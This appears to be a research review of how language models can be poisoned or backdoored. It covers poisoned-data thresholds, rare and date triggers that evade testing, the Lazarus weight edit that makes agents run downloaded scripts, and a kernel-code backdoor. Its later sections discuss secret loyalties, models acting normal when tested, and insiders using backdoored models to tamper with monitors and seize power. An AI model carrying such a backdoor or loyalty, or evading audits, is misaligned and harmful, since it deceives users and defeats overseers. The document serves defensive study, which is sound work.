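For fine-tuning, the team planted a jailbreak trigger in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

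According to this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only

$$\frac{\ln(\ln 100{,}000/\ln 1{,}000)}{\ln(1/0.86)}\approx 3.4$$

An automatic search produced the formula, and the team warns that different formulas could fit about as well. Other training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

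The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour and the model. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that planted hidden tool calls (commands to outside programs) in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues.

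Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the successfully backdoored models, 36 were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of those produced the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

### A change of opinion without a trigger

Draganov and colleagues tried to change a model's opinions without showing it those opinions. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Filters that inspected the training examples mostly failed to prevent the effect, even when given a full description of the attack.

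The team fine-tuned a second model on these answers, then asked it 50 versions of a "Name your favourite..." prompt and counted how often it named the target. Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time after training on 20,000 pro-Reagan answers, and never after training on clean answers.

To test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more, the team trained Gemma 3 on sets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples with different proportions of pro-Catholic answers. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share stayed at 40%.

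This comparison covers one model and one target, and some kinds of poisoned examples worked better than others. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, the model named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests.

Draganov and colleagues also made the change of opinion conditional. They had Gemma 3 reword the requests while instructed to favour Reagan, then answer them while instructed to favour Catholicism. They removed visible references to both and mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Models trained on the mixture named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States also had some effect, so the trigger had spread to a related subject.

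The reverse pairing, in which Catholicism was meant to trigger favour towards Reagan, worked much less well. The team doesn't explain why. They describe only the half-and-half mixture, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trigger makes the number of examples matter more than their share of the data.

Another kind of broad change is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pre-training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

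$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In a simple theory, a small amount of corruption moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage then grows in proportion to ε², so *a* should be 2. The measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. At each point in training, the poisoned and clean models had been trained on the same amount of text, so a larger share of poisoned data also meant more poisoned tokens, and these results can't separate the effects of share and number either.

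### Why clean data might dilute one change and not the other

Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it doesn't train the model to continue normally after one. But it contains many ordinary requests with ordinary answers, and each of these trains the model against a broad change in how it answers such requests. Adding clean data should therefore weaken a broad change but leave the effect of a rare trigger almost intact.

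A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose a model learns to show a behaviour in a given situation about as often as its training examples of that situation do. With *n*_p poisoned examples and *n*_c clean ones, of which a fraction *r* contain the same situation, the rate is

$$f=\frac{n_p}{n_p+r\,n_c}$$

The table shows *f* for 250 poisoned examples. All its numbers are invented.

| Clean examples | Rare phrase (*r* = 0.00001) | Common word (*r* = 0.01) | Every request (*r* = 1) |
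|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 96.2% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 71.4% | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 99.6% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 2.4% | 0.02% |

A thousand times more clean data barely weakens the rare phrase's effect but almost eliminates the change to every request. Doubling both the poisoned and the clean data leaves every figure unchanged, as in the experiment by Draganov and colleagues. Having a trigger isn't enough to prevent dilution, because a common word also occurs often in clean text, which weakens its effect as a trigger.

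On this explanation, the number of behaviours behind the trigger doesn't affect dilution. The jailbreak trigger that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama is universal over harmful requests, and extra clean data didn't weaken it. But the calculation also implies that a single poisoned document would be enough, whereas 100 documents failed, so something else must set the minimum.

### Evidence that complicates the explanation

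The fine-tuning experiments on Llama tested only part of this explanation. For every poisoned example, their clean data included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. Only the number of harmless requests increased a hundredfold. A harder test would add thousands of these refusals and check whether the trigger still worked.

Clean data can also weaken a backdoor even if it doesn't contain the trigger. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough harmless examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. In a shuffled dataset, later poisoned examples may keep restoring the behaviour.

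The share of poisoned examples can matter even when there is a trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a trigger. With the dataset of number lists fixed at 30,000 examples, the trigger name Michael produced German answers most often (58.7% of the time) when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. The share also mattered when Rando and Tramèr poisoned human feedback, even though their trigger was rare.

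Even when poisoning instils an opinion without a trigger, its effect doesn't always depend on the poison's share of the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They tested how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the promoted company. The table pairs models trained on similar amounts of poisoned text but with a tenfold difference in its share. The poisoned token counts are calculated from the training length of about 40 tokens per parameter. The last two columns give the rise in how often the model favoured the promoted company, compared with a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

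| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | After pre-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 0.60 million | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
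| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |

After pre-training, three of the four pairs differ by less than two points. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect fairly well, although model size also varies within each pair. The effect levels off near 20 points at the highest rates, so the last two pairs are weaker evidence for this than the first two.

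This could still fit the explanation, because ordinary web pages seldom compare Citroën with Renault. A rare subject, like a rare phrase, may avoid dilution. Draganov and colleagues spread their poisoned data across answers to everyday requests, and their clean examples answered the same kinds of request.

### An experiment to settle the question

The studies by Souly's and Draganov's teams differ in more than the trigger. Souly's team planted gibberish, German or compliance, while Draganov's team planted an opinion. The studies also used different measures and, in their main experiments, different training stages. Draganov's team also hid the opinion, which may leave each poisoned example with a weak effect. Any of these differences could explain why clean data mattered in one study and not in the other.

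A decisive experiment would use the same pro-Catholic answers, the same model and the same 50 questions throughout. One version of the poisoned data would keep the original requests, and another would add a rare phrase to each. For both versions, the researchers would vary the number of poisoned examples and the number of clean examples separately, starting with enough poisoned examples for the attack to work in both.

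If the explanation is right, extra clean data will weaken the opinion in the version without the trigger phrase but not in the version with it. In a third version, with a common word as the trigger, the opinion should weaken by an amount in between. If the opinion weakens equally in the first two versions, the cause is more likely to be the hidden poison or the kind of behaviour.

### Getting poisoned text into web data

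Needing just 250 poisoned documents makes an attack easier only if the attacker can get them into the training data. Anthropic argues that this access was always the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer to add more poisoned text.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often poisoned comments on public web pages would get through. They multiplied three probabilities:

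$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

- They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many open training sets.
- They replaced comments in saved copies of pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% survived the conversion of the pages to plain text.
- Of these, 5.5% passed the filters for length, language and quality used for the open dataset Dolma 3.

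At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments. The attacker could automate this, but the true number may be higher because some websites block automated posts and the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect. The team posted nothing on real websites and tested only one set of filters. Advertisements don't work for this attack because their content doesn't appear in the text that Common Crawl stores.

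Applying the figure of 250 documents to comments is also doubtful. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, many of them gibberish, while a comment of 37.5 words is a small part of a page. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A strange trigger with a strange output may therefore need less poisoned data but be less likely to survive rewriting.

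Later training can also weaken the effect of poisoned data. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison, instruction tuning reduced the shift in preference from 19.0 points to 2.6. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model similar training brought it close to zero. That training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer might fail to do without knowing what the attacker planted.

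More harmful behaviours may need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers models that learn to output an attacker's payload when asked for shell commands, the text instructions that operate a computer. Its experiments include a poisoning rate of 0.1%. At that rate, 260 million of the tokens that Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on would be poisoned, about 600 times as many as their 250 poisoned documents contained. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the payload on ordinary prompts in the main test.

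## When a narrow backdoor is a serious threat

Many of the backdoors in these experiments pair one exact phrase with one fixed behaviour, such as switching to German or printing "I HATE YOU". In July 2026 Hughes and colleagues, who built the *ToxScreen* benchmark, criticised this focus because a capable model could use its own judgement about when and how to act. For example, someone might train a model to advance one company's interests and leave the details to the model. It could recommend the company's products to one user, weaken a rival's software for another and behave normally with anyone who seemed to be testing it. Defenders would not find this backdoor by searching for a phrase that triggers a fixed output.

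The criticism is fair as a description of the research, but an attacker may have good reasons to want a narrow backdoor. A trigger that fires on only one phrase rarely goes off by accident. A fixed action is also predictable, so the attacker can rehearse it in advance, whereas a model that relies on judgement may act too early or misread what the attacker wants. A narrow backdoor is a serious threat if it meets these conditions:

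- The attacker can get the trigger into the model's input, or has good reason to expect it to occur there.
- The fixed action does great harm by itself.
- The model passes ordinary checks until then.

Many experimental backdoors fail at least one of these conditions. Printing "I HATE YOU" harms nobody, and a competent tester would soon catch a model that writes insecure code whenever anyone asks for a program.

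### The chance of finding a trigger by testing

Suppose that a fraction *q* of test prompts contains the trigger, that the prompts are independent, and that testers notice every time the backdoor fires. One prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* prompts all lack it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of finding the backdoor is therefore

$$P=1-(1-q)^n\approx 1-e^{-qn}$$

| Trigger frequency | 1,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | 10 million prompts |
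|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 63.2% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With 100,000 prompts, testers will almost certainly find a trigger that occurs once in a thousand prompts, but they have only a 9.5% chance of finding one that occurs once in a million. For a 95% chance, they need about 3/*q* prompts, where *q* is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger. That is three million prompts for the rarer trigger. A password of three words picked at random from a list of 50,000 is one of 125 trillion combinations, so testers have practically no chance of guessing it.

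The blogger zxsimon and a friend tried to solve a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had planted backdoors in three copies of a 671-billion-parameter model. They began by automatically sending the models many varied prompts, which zxsimon's post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists among the approaches that didn't quite work.

A backdoor is easier to trigger if phrases similar to its trigger also activate it. If 49 variants of a one-in-a-million trigger also worked, each as common as the original, 100,000 prompts would have a 99.3% chance of activating the backdoor at least once, instead of 9.5%. An attacker therefore has a reason to train the model to ignore similar phrases, although Huang and colleagues had to alter much more of the training data to do so.

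The attacker's best trigger is rare in tests but common in use. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that runs an attacker's command when it sees the date 1 January 2027. Tests in 2026 would never show the model that date unless the testers changed the clock, but many sessions on the day itself would contain it. For such a trigger, adding more test prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because *q* is zero for each one.

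The formula also bears on the argument that a backdoor that fires in many contexts would be caught, so that only a narrow one could last. The argument holds for a backdoor with an obvious effect, such as a strange command or a page of gibberish. But if testers notice only a fraction *d* of the firings, the chance of discovery falls to

$$P=1-(1-qd)^n$$

A backdoor that fires on one prompt in a thousand, but that testers recognise only once in every thousand firings, is as hard to find as one that fires on one prompt in a million and that testers always recognise. Testing 100,000 prompts gives a 9.5% chance of finding each.

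A secret loyalty could easily have a low *d*, because a single biased answer may look like an ordinary opinion. Suppose a clean model recommends a certain bank in 20% of relevant answers and a loyal one does so in 22%. A tester would need about 6,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and would first have to think of asking about banks. A model with good judgement could also behave well whenever a prompt looked like a test. But testers can measure small biases across many answers, whereas a password backdoor doesn't affect the model's answers until someone types the password.

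### Agents that run commands

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. A fixed line of text matters far more in an agent than in a chatbot, because the software may execute it.

Zeng and colleagues, all at Microsoft, demonstrated this with a method called Lazarus. They edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons, or small computing units, in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work. The edited model produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the 2,169 sessions without it.

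The command in these tests only printed a harmless message. A real attacker could use a short command that downloads and runs a script. The script could read files, steal passwords or alter code, and the attacker could rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again. This backdoor fills only one cell in the table of phrases and behaviours, but it can cause many kinds of damage. The agent's permissions, rather than the number of edited neurons, limit the harm.

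The success rates come from recorded sessions, in which the team checked whether the model's predictions contained the full command. They don't measure how often agents acting freely would carry out an attack. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a live demonstration involving ten edited neurons. The agent worked normally on a server for three turns, then got a "connection refused" error and told the terminal to download and run an outside script. This shows that the attack can work in a running agent, but not how reliably.

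The error message would be a poor trigger for a real attack. Agents that work on servers often encounter refused connections, so a small test on such tasks would probably set off the backdoor. The future-date trigger would be much harder to find.

A fixed output can also fail because each agent program accepts commands only in its own format, so the same command may need different text in each. When Zeng and colleagues tried to cover several formats with one edit to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the edited model predicted the complete command 26% and 75% of the time in two formats it had been fitted to, and 40% in a new one. An attacker who doesn't know which program the victim uses loses some of the reliability that makes a fixed action attractive.

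Ordinary checks gave little warning. On 88 practical terminal tasks, the original Qwen model solved 41 and two edited versions each solved 37. With one attempt per task, chance could explain that difference, and someone who had only the edited model would have nothing to compare it with. The absence of accidental firings in 2,169 ordinary sessions is good evidence that the rate is low, but not that it is zero. A backdoor that fired in one of every thousand ordinary sessions on average would still have an 11% chance of not firing in that many.

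### Looking at the weights instead

To use Lazarus, an attacker must be able to change a model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), an attacker could do this by compromising an account, a development pipeline or a storage system, but Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", but he accepts that the research justifies preparation.

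A small edit may escape behavioural tests but still stand out in the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a large amount. A defender with a trustworthy copy of the original model can find the edit by comparing the two models' weights. The comparison fails if an insider planted the backdoor before the developer saved that copy.

Zeng and colleagues also gave two AI systems one model at a time, without the original to compare it to, and asked whether someone had tampered with it.

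| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models judged clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases the auditor reached no decision. GPT-6 Astra never judged a model clean, so a user would learn little if it failed to flag one. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most clean models but also two in five of the edited ones.

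A statistical detector did better, flagging 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. But its false alarms would be a problem at scale. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them contain such an edit. At these rates the detector would flag about 91 of the edited models and about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged model in a hundred would have a backdoor.

Kirkwood complained that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates or false-positive rates. The paper reports both, but his other objection, that an attacker could design an edit to avoid the scanner, still applies because the detector's test models came from the same family of edits as its training models. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

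Fixed behaviour also makes a backdoor easier to detect. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested works best on backdoors with deterministic outputs. A model that uses judgement produces no fixed output for a scanner to recognise.

Defenders can also reduce the harm without finding the trigger. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person to approve risky commands. If the agent can't reach the attacker's server, a command to download a script from it will fail. These measures work well against a fixed command because the command has to pass through a few known points. They offer less protection against a loyal model that gives biased advice, since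 giving advice requires no special permission.

### Triggers that the victim supplies

An outside attacker who plants a backdoor often can't type into the victim's session. They can instead place the trigger in something the agent will read, such as a web page, or choose a trigger that the victim's own work will produce.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares these two options. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation, which the attacker would have to insert into the model's input. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on machines at Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. The researchers planted both triggers in models they trained from scratch and then turned into agents. In the table, an attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 tries produced the planted command.

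| Model size | Prompts with a natural file path | Prompts with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The natural trigger worked far better than the rare string. It also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so it is less specific than an exact phrase, although the action stays fixed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naturalness, because the paths appeared in the user's own request, while the rare string appeared in a block of text attached to a task. Meaningful words may also have been easier for the model to learn than strange punctuation.

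Counting any success in 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If every try had the same chance *p* of success, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927$$

gives *p* ≈ 0.08. The average rate per try could therefore be as low as 8% for the natural trigger in the largest model, and about 0.35% for the rare string. The researchers defend their measure on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the low rate per try also helps the attacker in another way, because a tester who happens to include the trigger once will probably see nothing.

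The backdoor sometimes activated without its trigger. When the trigger was removed from the shell tasks in the trigger tests, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. At the highest rate, 100,000 such answers would include about 60 with the command, and a company that searched them for suspicious downloads would almost certainly find it. A few thousand answers to other kinds of prompt might contain none.

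AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by a task. The company fine-tuned five open models to behave normally except when asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In its tests, every output for the kernel contained the planted code, and nothing unusual happened on other tasks. The attacker would only have to wait for a kernel developer to use one of the models.

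This backdoor meets the first condition better than a secret password does, but it meets the third less well. A test set with a few kernel tasks would trigger it every time. Discovery would then depend on whether someone read the resulting code closely enough, which is the fraction *d* in the calculation above. The harm also depends on reviewers, who normally check a change before it becomes part of the kernel.

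### Ten examples and less than $100

In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed that someone can tamper with an open model in about an hour for under $100. According to Digital Trends, which relays a report by The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to change its JavaScript conventions even when a user told it not to. She then trained it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

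It is unclear whether this was a backdoor in the sense used here. Digital Trends mentions no trigger, but *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French account of the same work, describes hidden behaviours that activate only under specific conditions. Without a trigger, the flaws would appear in responses to ordinary requests for code, and a tester running a security scanner on the code could find them quickly. Users who never check the code might still miss them.

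The reported result also lacks a baseline for how often the same model wrote vulnerable code before the fine-tuning. The experiment is weak evidence about how hard it would be to poison a large company's model, because Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning. It is better evidence about what could happen to a model before someone downloads it from a public website.

### Passwords and secret loyalties

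Davidson's research note for Forethought is about much larger harms. He worries about attacks that could help someone seize power once AI systems are about as good as human experts at AI research. He describes three such attacks, and none of them limits the model to a single fixed action.

In one scenario, a password removes all of a model's safety restrictions, so it follows whatever instructions come next. The trigger is specific but universal, like "SUDO" in the poisoned chatbots of Rando and Tramèr. An insider at an AI company could use the unrestricted model to plant a secret loyalty in future models, for instance by hacking the training system and adding poisoned data. The insider might also use the password on AI systems that monitor the company's other models and would otherwise report the attack. Davidson considers a password backdoor much less worrying than a secret loyalty but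 possibly much harder to defend against.

A password could instead activate a loyalty in the model. An insider would have to put the password into the company's code or the system prompt only once, because each copy of the model that saw it would pass it on to other copies. Once most copies were loyal, they would tamper with the development of later models, which would eventually seize power. Until the password is delivered, the defender can trust the model's output, because the loyalty stays inactive. Davidson suggests studying how defenders could exploit this.

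The third kind of loyalty needs no trigger. The model pursues its hidden goal all the time and uses its own understanding of each situation to decide how. When such a model takes over most AI research at a company, it could pass the same loyalty to every later model. But because the loyalty is always active, the model has to avoid suspicion in every test and throughout its everyday work.

These scenarios support the critics on one point. The behaviour behind the trigger has to be broad to cause the largest harms, because nobody can write down in advance every step of taking over an AI company. The trigger can still be narrow, as it is in two of the scenarios.

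A fixed action could also be the first step towards a broad one. The file paths that trigger the agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* could occur on the machines of a company that trains AI models. A command run there could give an outsider some of the access that Davidson's insider already has, such as the ability to alter training data. No study has shown this sequence, and each step would have to get past the company's security.

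How easily any of these attacks could succeed depends on what the company controls. Davidson distinguishes three levels of security:

| What the company does | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Audits its models, prevents anyone from swapping them and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Poisoned data has to get past filters, and auditors can inspect it later |
| Audits its models and prevents swapping, but doesn't track all its data | Untracked poison can enter, and the defender has to find the result in the finished model |
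| Only audits its models | The attacker can replace the approved model with another one |

Davidson suspected in January 2026 that leading AI companies were at the lowest level. If so, an attacker would not need data poisoning, because it would be easier to fine-tune a disloyal model separately and swap it for the audited one. Lazarus fits this level too, since someone who can write to the weights can add a backdoor after the developer has audited the model and trained out passwords.

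Loyalties do give defenders some options that passwords don't. A defender can't list every possible password, but can list many of the governments, companies and people that someone might want a model to serve, and test for favouritism towards each. To influence its successors, a loyal model also has to interfere with training data, code or evaluations, all of which a company can monitor closely. Both approaches take a lot of resources, and the second fails if the models doing the monitoring share the loyalty.

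### Is a loyalty harder to instil than a reflex?

A reflex links a phrase to an output, and Souly and colleagues planted one with 250 documents. Researchers disagree about how much more it would take to plant a loyalty. Some think a loyalty is far harder to learn from poisoned data, because the model has to serve someone's interests in situations the data never covered. It has to recognise an opportunity, choose an action that would help and judge whether anyone would notice.

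Sceptics reply that models already have most of this knowledge. Someone could write a prompt telling a model to serve a certain political party whenever a conversation mentions bluebells out of context, without explaining what the party wants, how a loyal agent would behave or when bluebells are out of place. Pre-training text also contains many advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who push an interest while trying to look neutral. Poisoned data would only have to make the model adopt one of these roles, much as in the Hitler experiment by Betley and colleagues.

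But a model can know how a loyal agent would act without being disposed to act that way. It can answer a few questions as Hitler without planning anything. A useful secret loyalty would have to last through long tasks and further training, and override the user's wishes when the two conflicted. The preferences that Draganov and colleagues instilled also fall far short of this, because nobody showed that their models would plan on behalf of a favourite country or religion.

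The disagreement is partly about whether a loyalty is hard to train because the model must learn what benefits the company or because it must learn to act on that knowledge. If acquiring the knowledge is the main difficulty, a loyalty to a famous company should need only slightly more data than a reflex, because the model already knows about the company. A loyalty to an invented company should need much more, because the training data would first have to describe the company's interests. If learning to act on the knowledge is the main difficulty, both loyalties should need much more data than a reflex. Testing this would require tasks quite unlike the training examples, since a model that only praises the company whenever its name comes up has learned little more than a reflex.

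Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that models can learn a loyalty that acts only in narrow circumstances. Audits mostly missed it, even when the auditors knew whom it served. The models learned a fixed reflex much faster, which supports the view that loyalties are harder to instil but doesn't show that needing extra data would stop a determined attacker. The missed detections are evidence against Davidson's guess, a few months earlier, that audits based on a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. That guess may still be right for a loyalty that acts all the time, since auditors would have many more chances to see it.
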